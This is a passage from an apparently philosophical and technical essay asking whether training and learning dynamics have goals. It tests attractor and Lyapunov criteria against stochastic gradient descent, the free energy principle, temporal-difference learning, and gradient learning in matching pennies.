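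In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) analyze a continuous-time model of training. They define Φ as the negative logarithm of the steady distribution, scaled by the noise level, and prove that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. In the image classifiers they examined, the noise was confined to roughly 0.3% to 2% of the directions.

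They also identify a quantity that always falls, the relative entropy between the current distribution over weights and the steady one, which measures how much the two differ. Up to a constant, and with the same scaling, this quantity is the average of Φ minus a multiple of the distribution's entropy, or spread. Noisy training therefore favours a spread-out distribution and low values of Φ, which need not be low values of the loss.

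Chaudhari and Soatto also conclude that the most likely paths are closed loops in the space of weights. This assumes that the rotating part of the force has no sources or sinks. As evidence, they report that the weights of a small network trained for 100,000 passes through its data had slow periodic components. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the frequency spectrum has no sharp peaks and a slow drift could produce a similar pattern.

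Later work still includes these currents. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) separates the force on the weights into a part that pulls them towards probable states and a rotating part that helps them leave an attractor. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes currents that persist after the training loss has levelled off.

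Using relative entropy as the Lyapunov function restores the criterion but makes it far too permissive. Relative entropy describes a large collection of runs rather than the one network an engineer is training. It also never rises for any random process that has a steady distribution and whose next state depends only on its present one. Shuffling a pack of cards is such a process. Each shuffle makes the probabilities of the possible orders more nearly equal, or at least no less so. If a falling relative entropy were enough for a goal, shuffling would have a goal even if nobody wanted the cards mixed.

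### Going uphill to get lower

Richard Watson would deny that steady descent is a mark of goals. In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023), he uses a ball that only rolls downhill as the baseline for behaviour without agency. The ball stops in the first hollow it reaches, even if a lower valley lies behind the next ridge. A goal-directed system will climb the ridge to reach the lower valley, accepting a short-term loss for a long-term gain.

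An objective function ranks the possible outcomes, and an energy function describes how the system moves. For a ball rolling downhill, the two are the same. A system can climb out of a hollow in the objective only if its energy function differs from the objective, for example because it includes internal variables that an observer does not see. But a different energy function could lead anywhere. To count as goal-directed, the system must end up somewhere better, and it must do so because it has information about the landscape. Random kicks that knock a ball out of a hollow do not meet this requirement, which excludes most of what minibatch noise could contribute.

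By this standard gradient flow, the best case for the Lyapunov criterion, scores zero, and momentum scores slightly more. Suppose the loss is x²/2 between x = 1 and about x = −0.6, where it peaks at a ridge of height 0.18 before falling into a deeper valley. Gradient flow from x = 1 stops at 0. With the friction in the earlier example, momentum would carry the weight as far as −0.73 if the parabola continued, so the weight crosses the ridge. Watson accepts a ball rolling with momentum like this as a minimal case, because its speed stores a little information about the slopes it has crossed.

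But if the valley behind the ridge is shallower than the one at 0, the same momentum can leave the weight at a point with higher loss. The loss plus the kinetic energy never rises in either landscape, so the Lyapunov criterion can't distinguish them. Watson's account distinguishes them by comparing the final loss with the loss that plain descent would have reached.

Training with large steps is harder to classify. At the edge of stability, the loss rises for a while, and the swings that raise it also move the weights to a flatter region where training can continue. This looks like delayed gratification, although Cohen and colleagues prove that, from the same point and at the same step size, the central flow never lowers the loss faster than gradient flow does. The advantage of large steps is that they use less computation, which the loss does not measure. Whether the temporary rise in loss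 is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the engineer counts computation as well as loss.

I think Watson's argument refutes the claim that the low values of a Lyapunov function are the goal. Even his more capable systems move by descending some energy function, so they satisfy the Lyapunov criterion just as the plain ball does. They differ from the ball in how that function relates to a separate objective. But a system can have a goal without going uphill. A woman who walks straight across an empty room to a door has a goal and makes no detour. She would walk round a chair if someone put one in her way, so the test should be what a system would do if blocked.

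Engineers supply the objective in training, but in nature usually nobody does. Watson derives it from the system's parts instead. His example is a network of simple units whose connections impose conflicting constraints. The network settles into an arrangement that satisfies some of them, and occasional shocks make it start again from a different state. Meanwhile, the connections slowly adjust to reinforce combinations of units that often occur together.

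This enlarges the basins of the arrangements that the network visits most. Better arrangements tend to have larger basins, so the network becomes more likely to satisfy more of the original constraints, sometimes by passing through worse arrangements on the way. It does this without a teacher or reward. Watson concedes that this only moves the problem. Someone still has to say what the parts are supposed to do, since a ball that gets stuck may just be behaving as balls normally do.

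### The free energy principle

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, needs no separate objective because it defines a system's preferences by its steady distribution. A system counts as preferring the states it is usually found in, and rare states count as surprising. The surprise of a state with probability p is −ln p. In the example with uneven noise, the weights would therefore count as preferring (1, 0) to (0, 1), although the engineer's loss ranks them equally. A marble jostled by air molecules would count as preferring the bottom of its bowl, so this definition also faces the equilibrium problem.

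The full principle adds a claim about inference. Suppose a system has an inside and an outside, and a boundary through which all influence between them passes. Friston calls the boundary a Markov blanket. The principle treats the internal states as encoding a guess Q about the hidden states s outside, given an observation o at the boundary. The free energy is

F = −ln P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)].

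The first term is the surprise of the observation. The second is the relative entropy between the guess and the correct inference, which is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. A system can lower F by improving its guess or by acting so that its observations are less surprising. For example, an animal that is too warm can register that it is hot or move into the shade.

Beni and Friston (2024) accept in *Carving teleology at its joints* that this makes goals very common. They write that a cup of tea cooling to room temperature is goal-directed in a basic sense, as is evolution by natural selection. To distinguish agents from these, they add the condition of temporal depth, which a system meets if its model of the world covers the future consequences of actions it might take. Someone who adds cold milk to hot tea expects to scald her tongue if she drinks it now, and she can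 also take a careful sip to find out how hot it is. She selects an action by its expected free energy, which combines how bad the outcome is expected to be with how much information the action is expected to provide. The tea has no such model, and natural selection favours what works now without comparing possible futures.

Training by gradient descent also lacks temporal depth, since each step uses only the current gradient and, with momentum, the previous step. This matches Watson's low score for it. The condition also gives a sensible result for the woman who walks straight to the door, provided she has considered where walking will take her.

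Beni and Friston's second way of describing the contrast works less well. They say the tea is Markovian, meaning its future depends only on its present state, and a planning agent is not. But a ball with momentum is also non-Markovian if we record only its position, because the same position can lead to different futures. It becomes Markovian if we include its velocity, and the tea drinker also becomes Markovian once we include the state of her brain. She differs from the tea in what her internal states represent, which an observer cannot find out by checking whether a list of variables is complete.

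Other critics have questioned the mathematics. Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) that different papers had defined Markov blankets in non-equivalent ways, and gave counterexamples to a central step in the original argument. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022) that the required conditions held only for a narrow range of settings in simple linear systems with noise.

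A weather vane illustrates both problems that Aguilera and colleagues raise. The wind's direction e turns the vane b, which turns a pointer i indoors. The equations are e' = −e, b' = e − b and i' = b − i, with equal and independent noise added to each. The wind can affect the pointer only through the vane, but the vane is still not a blanket in the steady distribution. If it were, the pointer would give no further information about the wind once we knew the vane's present angle. Given that angle, a correlation of about −0.04 remains between the wind and the pointer, because the pointer also reflects where the vane was a moment ago.

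The other problem is that a state's average rate of change can differ from the rate at which its average changes. When the vane is at 1, the pointer is at 0.58 on average and rising at an average rate of 0.42. But the vane tends to be swinging back, so the average pointer position for the vane's current angle is falling at 0.39. Treating the two rates as the same gives the wrong direction here.

Karl Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied to Biehl and colleagues in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2021). They took the objections to apply to an early formulation, and discussed which circulating flows are compatible with a blanket. Beni and Friston use a version that states the condition for whole paths instead of momentary states. It requires the history of the inside to be independent of the history of the outside, given the history of the boundary.

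The weather vane passes this test. Given the vane's full history, the pointer provides no further information about the wind, and the pointer's average path obeys the same equation as the pointer, without the noise. The revision therefore resolves both objections in this example. But the pointer merely follows the vane, so satisfying the condition is no evidence of a goal. That leaves only temporal depth to distinguish the pointer from the tea drinker.

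## Temporal-difference learning: convergence without a loss

A training process with a fixed loss can descend it, as gradient flow does. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, often has no such function. Richard Sutton proposed one of its basic methods, temporal-difference (TD) learning, in 1988. TD learning predicts how much reward will follow each state and corrects each prediction towards a target that contains another of its own predictions, so the target changes as the predictions change.

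The value of a state is the total reward that follows it, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. Suppose the system moves from state a to state b and yields a reward r. TD learning then moves the estimate v(a) a fraction of the way toward the target r + γv(b). The difference between the target and the estimate is the TD error.

Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 back to state 1. The step from state 3 to state 1 gives a reward of 1, and the other steps give 0. With γ = 0.9, the true values of the three states are about 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69. If all three estimates start at 0 and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, the first lap changes only the estimate for state 3, which rises to 0.5. On the second lap, the target for state 2 is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, up from 0 on the first lap, even though the route and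 the rewards are the same.

### The average update in the loop

Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the differences between the estimates and the true values. Each state receives a third of the updates, so with small steps the errors approximately follow

z₁' = (0.9z₂ − z₁)/3, z₂' = (0.9z₃ − z₂)/3, z₃' = (0.9z₁ − z₃)/3.

In matrix form this is z' = −Az, with A = (I − 0.9P)/3, where I is the identity matrix and P is the cyclic shift that turns (z₁, z₂, z₃) into (z₂, z₃, z₁). With a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 updates.

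If this were steepest descent on some smooth function, any two errors would influence each other equally, because the function's mixed second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation. Here a rise of 1 in z₂ adds 0.3 to the rate of change of z₁, but a rise in z₁ adds nothing to the rate of change of z₂. The matrix A is therefore not symmetric, and the process has no potential. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits the general result to Barnard, who showed in 1993 that methods of this kind are not true gradient descent. Their updates include the effect of a weight change on the estimate but omit its effect on the target.

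Nevertheless, V = |z|²/2, half the sum of the squared errors, always falls. By the chain rule,

V' = −z · Az = −(|z|² − 0.9 z · Pz)/3.

The product z · Pz is z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₁, which is never larger than |z|². So V' is at most −0.1|z|²/3, and V shrinks at a relative rate of at least 0.067 per unit of time. V is therefore a strict Lyapunov function, and the true values are an attractor whose basin is the whole state space, even though the process is not gradient descent on any loss.

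Individual estimates can get worse during learning. If the errors are (0, −1, 0), the estimate for state 1 is exactly right, but it starts to fall at a rate of 0.3 because its target includes the wrong estimate for state 2. V still falls because the estimate for state 2 improves faster than the estimate for state 1 worsens. Convergence is slowest when all three errors are equal, because each target's error is then nine-tenths as large as the estimate's own, and the errors take about 21 units of time to halve. Differences between the errors shrink much faster. They also rotate about once every 24 units of time, but they shrink by a factor of about 100,000 during one turn, so the spiral is too small to notice in the estimates.

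If each step instead goes either way round the loop with equal probability, any two errors influence each other equally, so the process does have a potential. But z · Pz has the same value as before, so from any given starting error, V falls at the same rate as in the one-way process. The rotating part of the one-way process moves z at right angles to itself and leaves V unchanged. The fall in V therefore does not show whether a potential exists.

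*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) extends this comparison to larger problems. It compares the average TD update with the gradient of a particular quadratic function. Up to scale, the two have the same component in the direction of the endpoint, but they may differ in perpendicular directions. They coincide if the system is reversible, meaning that in the long run moves between any two states are equally common in both directions.

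Adjusting the estimate and its target together to reduce the average squared TD error would give learning in the loop a true loss. Leemon Baird proposed methods based on this idea in 1995. With this change, an error shared by all three states in the loop would fade ten times more slowly than under TD learning, so having a true loss is no advantage there.

### Fewer weights than states

Most practical problems have too many states to estimate each one's value separately. A common solution is to describe every state by a few numbers, called features, and estimate its value as a weighted sum of them. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning with such linear features converges with probability one under fairly mild conditions. The step sizes must shrink suitably, and the program must update each state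 as often as the process visits it, which is called on-policy learning. Their theorem assumes that the process is not periodic. The loop is periodic, but they note that the proof does not need this assumption.

Each average update can be described as a step of steepest descent on an error function whose target is held fixed. That function changes at every step, so the whole run is not steepest descent. The run converges because two operations together draw all estimates towards a single point. The first replaces every estimate by its target, which multiplies the distance from the true values by at most γ, provided that each state's error is weighted by how often the process visits that state. The second is needed because the features usually cannot represent the targets exactly. It moves to the closest estimates they can represent, which never increases the distance between two sets of estimates,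 measured in the same way. As a result, the squared distance from the final weights falls on average.

That point need not be the most accurate one. In the one-way loop, suppose a single weight w gives the estimates 3w, 2w and w. This is a poor choice because the true values rise from state 1 to state 3. The best fit is w = 1.38, but TD learning settles at w = 0.24, where the typical error is 1.9 times as large as at the best fit. A run that starts at the best fit moves steadily away from it, and its predictions keep getting worse. For γ = 0.9, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound allows the final error to be ten times the smallest possible, and an improvement they credit to V. Papavassiliou reduces this to about 2.3.

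This process has only one weight, so it cannot rotate and does have a potential, proportional to (w − 0.24)². By both the attractor and the Lyapunov criteria, its goal is w = 0.24, although an engineer who wanted accurate predictions would prefer w = 1.38.

### Divergence

Off-policy learning, in which the program updates states at frequencies other than those at which the system visits them, can diverge. Suppose the first of two states leads to the second, which leads only to itself, and there are no rewards. One weight w gives them the estimates w and 2w, so w = 0 is exactly right. With γ = 0.9, both targets are 1.8w. An update of the first state pushes w away from 0 in proportion to 0.8w, and an update of the second pulls it back in proportion to 0.4w. The system spends nearly all its time in the second state, so w shrinks if the updates match the visits. If more than a third of the updates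 go to the first state, w grows without limit.

Baird's counterexample, also from 1995, is the best-known case of this kind. A common version has seven states, eight weights, a discount factor of 0.99 and no rewards. The policy under evaluation always leads to the seventh state, but the policy that generates the data leads there only one time in seven. Setting every weight to zero would give exactly the right values, but TD learning diverges from typical starting weights, however small the step size.

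When the two-state program updates both states equally often, the average rule is w' = 0.2w. Since −w² falls everywhere except at 0, the program's goal under the Lyapunov criterion would be ever larger errors. It seems more natural to say that the program has failed to reach its goal, as Rosenblueth and colleagues say of the patient who cannot steady a glass of water. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) describes several later algorithms for off-policy learning that descend an actual loss, based on the gap between the estimates and the closest representable version of their targets.

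Convergence also depends on how far each step moves towards the target. Fitted Q-iteration freezes the target, fits the estimates to it completely, and then computes a new target. Wu (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, shows that with linear features this method and TD learning solve the same system of equations by different iterations, and that TD learning can converge where fitted Q-iteration does not. For example, suppose a state with estimate w leads to one with estimate −2w, there are no rewards, and the program makes updates only from the first state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is −1.8w. Small TD steps bring w to 0, but complete fits send it from 1 to −1.8 to 3.24. Both methods leave w = 0 unchanged, but it is an attractor only for TD learning.

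With nonlinear estimates, even on-policy learning can diverge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy built a process with three states and no costs, so the true values are all zero. The estimates depend on one weight, and as the weight grows they spiral outward in a plane. Each target is the current set of estimates, shrunk towards zero and turned through an angle. Because of the turn, the point on the spiral closest to the target lies further out than the current point, so learning carries the estimates away from zero. The same kind of rotation was harmless in the three-state loop because the estimates could move in any direction. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call their example somewhat contrived and leave open whether neural networks can behave this way.

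Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, give a condition under which a neural network does converge. They study a two-layer network in the limit of very many neurons, and add noise and a penalty on large weights. At each moment, they compare how well the network fits its current target, counting the penalty and the effect of the noise, with the best it could do if that target stayed fixed. With a fixed target, this gap would close at a rate set by a number a, but the target's movement counteracts this with a strength of at most b. If a is larger than b, the gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(a−b)t), and the distribution of the network's weights converges to a unique endpoint. The noise and the penalty shift that endpoint away from the true values, and they bound the size of this shift.

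### Convergence to a region

These results all concern predictions for a fixed policy. If a program also uses its predictions to choose actions, its policy changes as it learns, and so do the values it is learning to predict. SARSA(0), for example, estimates the value of each action in each state by TD learning, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally takes a random one.

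Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* analyses a version of SARSA with linear features that changes its policy only between episodes. If the policy stayed the same, the weights would converge to a fixed point that depends on the policy. But Gordon had already shown that SARSA can switch back and forth between policies forever, which researchers call chattering.

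A model with one weight, w, illustrates the problem. When w is positive, the program follows a policy whose updates move w towards −1, and otherwise it follows one whose updates move w towards 1. Each policy's updates eventually cause a switch to the other. If each step covers a tenth of the distance to the current policy's fixed point, w ends up alternating between about 0.05 and −0.05, far from both fixed points. Smaller steps make the jumps smaller, but the program keeps switching policies.

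Gordon proved that the weights in SARSA(0) may wander within a bounded region but cannot diverge. There are only finitely many policies, so some ball contains all their fixed points. Let H be zero inside a ball of radius C and equal to the squared distance from the ball outside it. If C is large enough, an update under any policy lowers H on average whenever the weights are well outside the ball, so the weights converge to the ball with probability one.

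This is more than the invariant-set criterion requires, because weights that start outside the region also move into it. But any larger ball would work equally well, so the proof does not single out a region as the goal. Gordon also concedes that the bound is too loose to give much reason to think the estimates inside the ball are useful.

Q-learning, a related method, uses the highest-valued next action in its target even when the program takes another. It can diverge with linear features. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes this mainly to positive feedback: as the weights grow, standard policies become too greedy and exploit errors in the estimates, which makes the weights grow further. The paper therefore recommends looking for behaviour policies that break this loop.

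Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) analyse such a policy in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$*. Sean Meyn had used the same policy in 2024 to prove that the weights stay bounded. It chooses actions partly at random and divides the weights by their overall size before comparing actions, so that large weights do not make it greedier. With suitable settings, the average squared size of the weights falls to a bounded level at a known rate. Liu and colleagues also prove that Q-learning converges to the optimal values when it instead keeps a separate estimate for every state and action.

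Changing the policy more smoothly can restore convergence to a point. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) reports that linear SARSA has a unique endpoint if its policy changes gradually enough as the estimates change. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes Q-learning with function approximation as not fully understood.

### Steepest descent with another measure of distance

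The claim that TD learning in the loop has no potential depends on how one measures distance. The steepest direction is the one that lowers a function most per unit of distance moved, so it changes if steps in one direction count as longer. A Riemannian metric assigns lengths to small steps and angles between them, and it can vary from point to point.

*Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function* (Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, 2012) proves that any process with a strict Lyapunov function is steepest descent on that function under some such metric, except at its fixed points. "Strict" means that the function falls wherever the process is moving. For the errors (0, −1, 0) in the loop, the direction of motion is about 42 degrees from the ordinary direction of steepest descent on V. Any small step from that point can be split into a part along the motion and a part along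 the surface where V is constant. The proof defines a metric in which these two parts are perpendicular, so the motion leaves the surface at a right angle, as steepest descent must. Adjusting the length that the metric assigns to the first part makes the speed correct. This works at every point where V is falling. *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional* (Brooks and Maas, 2022) studies when such a metric can also be smooth.

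The construction fails at the fixed point of the loop. Near this point, a smooth Lyapunov function is approximately a quadratic bowl, described by a symmetric matrix H. A metric that extends continuously to the fixed point is given there by a single symmetric matrix G, which assigns every step a positive length. Steepest descent would then require A = G⁻¹H, and a product of this form has only real eigenvalues. But A has eigenvalues 0.033 and 0.483 ± 0.260i, and the imaginary parts describe the rotation of the errors.

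The geometric reason is that a fixed stretching of the state space turns G into ordinary distance. In the stretched space, steepest descent on a quadratic bowl shrinks the errors along fixed perpendicular axes and cannot rotate them. Away from the fixed point, the metric can vary with direction, which allows the trajectory to turn. Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proves that no twice-differentiable Lyapunov function avoids the problem, and notes that damped second-order equations, such as that of a lightly damped pendulum, often have it too.

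Anyone who argues that TD learning has no goal because it has no loss must therefore explain why ordinary distance is the right measure. This is not obvious, because changing the units of a single weight changes the direction of steepest descent. But the theorem builds its metric from the motion itself, which makes the motion steepest descent by construction, so calling it steepest descent adds nothing to the fact that V falls.

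### A Lyapunov function found after the fact

V has a similar weakness, because it measures the distance to z = 0, where the process ends. Observing where a process settles and then saying that it reduces its distance to that place may only restate that it converges. Massera's construction has the same weakness, since it requires the solutions in advance.

Giesl, Hafstein and Suhr (2022), in *Existence of Complete Lyapunov Functions with Prescribed Orbital Derivative*, show that one can choose the rate at which a complete Lyapunov function falls in any closed and bounded region that contains no chain components. Two observers can therefore assign quite different rates of progress to the same run, with no basis in the dynamics for preferring either.

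One response is to accept only functions that one can calculate without knowing the endpoint. The gap that Settai and colleagues use is a good candidate because it depends only on the current network and its current target. For the loop, without noise or a penalty, this gap is half the average squared TD error. It also falls at a relative rate of at least 0.067, and a program could calculate it from the rewards, the route and its current estimates.

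But in the loop, each average TD error is three times the rate at which that estimate is changing, so the errors shrink exactly when learning slows down. The coffee's cooling also slows, and one can measure this with a thermometer and a clock, without knowing the temperature of the room. So being able to calculate a function in advance does not make its low values a goal.

V is easier to defend because it also measures prediction error. The true value of a state is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it, which anyone can calculate by going round the loop, without running the learning algorithm. The process settles at these true values, so its distance from the endpoint is also the error of its predictions. A fall in V therefore means that the predictions are improving, as well as that the process is settling. With one weight, however, the prediction error can rise while the distance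 from w = 0.24 falls, and 0.24 has little significance except as the weight at which the average correction is zero.

Even an independent description of the endpoint is not sufficient for a goal. A wall thermometer gives the temperature the coffee will reach without reference to the coffee. The predictions differ from the coffee's endpoint because they have a use, like the marble in Bedau's balance organ. A program such as SARSA uses them to choose its actions and loses reward when their errors lead it to choose worse ones.

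## Matching pennies: learning that circles without settling

In TD learning, a program's targets move because its own estimates change. In a game, they can also move because an opponent is learning. Matching pennies is about the simplest game in which this happens. Two players, Ann and Bob, each show one side of a penny. Bob wins a penny from Ann if the sides match, and Ann wins one from Bob if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning one player wins whatever the other loses.

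Suppose Ann shows heads with probability ½ + x and Bob with probability ½ + y. The pennies match with probability ½ + 2xy, so Bob wins an average of 4xy pennies per game from Ann. The only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is x = y = 0.

Now let each player follow their own gradient, steadily changing their probability of heads in the direction that raises their own average winnings. The slope is −4y for Ann and 4x for Bob. In suitable units of time, the pair obeys

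x' = −y, y' = x.

If Ann starts at 70% heads and Bob at 50%, Bob begins to show more heads to match Ann. Once Bob favours heads, Ann moves towards tails. By the time Bob reaches 70% heads, Ann is at 50% and still falling, so Bob then begins to show fewer heads too. After 6.28 units of time, both are back where they started.

The quantity x² + y² changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the pair (x, y) stays at a constant distance from the equilibrium. The same equations describe small swings of a frictionless pendulum. As with the pendulum, a push moves the pair permanently to a different circle, and no circle is an attractor.

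### The recurrence theorem

Learning rules other than the gradient rule also circle. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a broad family of rules called Follow the Regularized Leader. Each player keeps a score for every action, equal to the total that action would have earned so far against the opponent's actual play. The player then chooses the probabilities that maximise the average score minus a penalty that discourages relying on a single action.

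A penalty based on squared probabilities gives the gradient rule. One based on entropy gives the replicator dynamics of evolutionary biology, in which an action's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. In matching pennies, the replicator dynamics keep the product a(1 − a)b(1 − b) constant, where a and b are the players' probabilities of heads. The orbits are nearly circular close to the equilibrium and squarer further out.

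The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, one in which both players use every action with positive probability. These rules are then Poincaré recurrent, meaning almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its start again and again. The result holds even if the two players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of players who each play zero-sum games against their neighbours. With three actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, the joint state has four dimensions, and a trajectory can keep returning near its start without ever repeating exactly.

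The proof describes the state by score differences, such as Ann's score for heads minus her score for tails, because only these differences affect her choice. The rate at which Ann's difference changes depends on what Bob is doing and not on the difference itself, and the same is true for every player and action. Liouville's formula then implies that the flow preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points may stretch and bend but keeps the same volume. Volume need not be preserved in the space of probabilities. Under the squared penalty, for example, a whole range of scores leads to the same choice, "always heads".

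The proof also needs a conserved quantity. For each player, let s be the list of scores, x* the equilibrium probabilities, and M(s) the highest value of score minus penalty that the player can reach. The quantity is

G = Σ [M(s) − s · x*],

summed over the players. It changes at a rate equal to the sum of the players' advantages, where an advantage is how much more a player is earning now than the equilibrium strategy would earn against the same opponent. In matching pennies the equilibrium strategy earns 0 whatever the opponent does, so Ann's advantage is −4xy, Bob's is 4xy, and the sum is zero. The advantages cancel in the same way in every zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium.

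Because G is constant, the score differences stay in a bounded region, and Poincaré's recurrence theorem of 1890 completes the proof. If a small ball of starting points fills a thousandth of the region, so does its image after each unit of time. At most 1,000 such images fit without overlapping, so two of the first 1,001 must overlap. Running both back in time by the same amount shows that some points of the ball return to it within 1,000 units. Repeating the argument with smaller balls gives the full result.

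If the game has no interior equilibrium, G falls for a while. Suppose, for example, that Ann can also forfeit, which costs her two pennies. No equilibrium includes forfeiting, and her probability of doing it falls toward zero. G then levels off, and the play keeps circling with only heads and tails. By the attractor and Lyapunov criteria, the goal of this larger process would be that Ann never forfeits. The rules converge to a single point only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and that equilibrium assigns each player a single action.

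Because the flow preserves volume, it cannot have a bounded attractor smaller than the region it fills. All the points in a slightly larger set around such an attractor would end up arbitrarily close to it, so the larger set would have to lose volume. Recurrence also rules out a strict continuous Lyapunov function for any smaller target set, much as exact repetition did for the frictionless pendulum. Ann and Bob's joint learning therefore has no goal under a strict reading of either criterion.

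### A mass on a spring

Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, explain the conserved quantity as an energy. In a Hamiltonian system, such as a mass on a spring, a position q and a momentum p change according to q' = ∂H/∂p and p' = −∂H/∂q, where H is the energy. In matching pennies, Ann's deviation x corresponds to the position, Bob's deviation with its sign reversed corresponds to the momentum, and the energy is (x² + y²)/2. For other learning rules in the family, the position is Ann's accumulated past play.

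Since the energy is constant, the players never come close to an interior equilibrium unless they start close to it. Bailey and Piliouras compare describing such a game by its equilibrium to describing the Earth and the Moon by a single point. This is a good reason not to call the equilibrium the pair's goal merely because it lies at the centre of the orbit.

They also prove that coordination games, in which the players win and lose together, are Hamiltonian. If Ann won whenever Bob did, the equations would be x' = y, y' = x. These equations preserve area and conserve x² − y², yet from almost every starting point the players settle on both always showing heads or both always showing tails. The volume argument does not apply because the score differences grow without limit. The shared winnings 4xy also rise throughout, so −4xy is a potential. By both criteria, the pair has the goal of matching.

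The comparison suggests a defence of the verdict on matching pennies. Ann and Bob share a goal when they win together, but not when one can win only at the other's expense. Each can still have an individual goal. If Bob stopped learning at 70% heads, Ann would move steadily to always showing tails and win 0.4 pennies per game on average. Even while Bob is learning, Ann does well by one standard. According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, her average shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by time.

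The defence works less well when the players control their probabilities indirectly. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces samples, such as images, while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each learns by adjusting its weights. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study a simplified version in which smooth functions turn each player's parameters into probabilities for a hidden zero-sum game. When each player has two actions, the orbits are periodic from any starting point where neither function is flat and both players can reach their equilibrium probabilities by following their gradients. With more actions, the process is recurrent for certain functions, including the common S-shaped one.

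From other starts, the players can get stuck. Suppose Ann's function has a local peak at 40% heads, although distant parameter values would give more, and Bob's has a local low point at 30%. If both start nearby, Ann tries to show more heads because Bob favours tails, and Bob tries to show fewer because Ann favours tails. Ann reaches her peak and Bob his low point, and both stop there because small changes to their parameters no longer affect the probabilities. Ann loses 0.08 pennies per game, though she could win by jumping to a parameter value that gives more than 50% heads. The players' interests are as opposed as before, but by both criteria the pair now has a goal, which is the point where they stop. Flokas and colleagues regard that point as an artefact of the functions.

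### Where the starting point is remembered

Samengo holds that a process is goal-directed exactly when many initial states end up in few final ones, so that the entropy of the system falls. A flow that preserves volume cannot do this, because whatever distribution of starting points an observer chooses, the states are no more concentrated later. The pair therefore has no goal by this standard either.

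Ann's strategy can appear to converge when viewed alone. Suppose Bob always starts at 50%, while Ann may start anywhere from 30% to 70%. A quarter of a turn later, Ann is at 50% in every case, and Bob is at the percentage where Ann began. Ann's different starting states have all led to the same state, but Bob's strategy now contains the information about where she started.

Samengo's own example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass only from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. An observer who watches only the gas could say that the gas tends to shrink. But the demon's memory, blank at first, now records where each molecule came from, and the total entropy of the gas and demon has not changed. As with the damped pendulum and the air around it, whether the process counts as goal-directed depends on where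 the observer draws the system's boundary.

Bob at exactly 50% corresponds to the demon's blank memory. After another quarter turn, Ann's probabilities are spread out again, so her apparent goal is short-lived. To make it last, someone would have to replace Bob with a fresh opponent at 50% every quarter turn. Ann would then return to 50% after any push, and the discarded opponents would carry away the record of her deviations. Samengo similarly argues that agents in general need a supply of order and a way to get rid of disorder to reach their goals repeatedly. The observer's choice of boundary does not determine whether the information leaves for good.

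### Steps, turns and damping

A computer updates the probabilities in steps. With steps of 0.1, the new values are x − 0.1y and y + 0.1x, and the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by exactly 1% per step. Bailey and Piliouras explain that each step follows a tangent to the circle, so it lands outside. The same argument covers the rest of their family in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, and Flokas and colleagues extend it to some of their hidden games.

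A pair that starts 0.2 from the equilibrium is 0.5 away after about 184 steps, or nearly three turns. Smaller steps delay this but do not prevent it. If the players set any probability above 1 to 1 and any below 0 to 0, the set of states at least 0.5 from the equilibrium is an attractor, and its basin includes everything except the equilibrium itself. By the attractor criterion, the pair has acquired the goal of staying away from the equilibrium.

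The outcome also depends on whether the players update at the same time. If Ann updates first and Bob responds to her new probability, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant and their probabilities move around an ellipse. Flokas and colleagues credit Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras with the general result that taking turns restores recurrence.

Damping makes the process converge. Suppose each player pays a small charge for departing from 50%, so that x' = −y − ex and y' = x − ey. In continuous time, any positive e turns x² + y² into a strict Lyapunov function. With steps of 0.1, the squared distance is multiplied at each step by

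(1 − 0.1e)² + 0.01,

which is less than 1 once e exceeds about 0.05. At e = 0.04 the squared distance grows by 0.2% per step, and at e = 0.06 it shrinks by 0.2%. The threshold is roughly half the step size, so halving the steps is enough to make the pair converge at e = 0.04. In terms of money, e = 0.05 means a charge of 2.5% of a penny per game for a player who always shows the same side.

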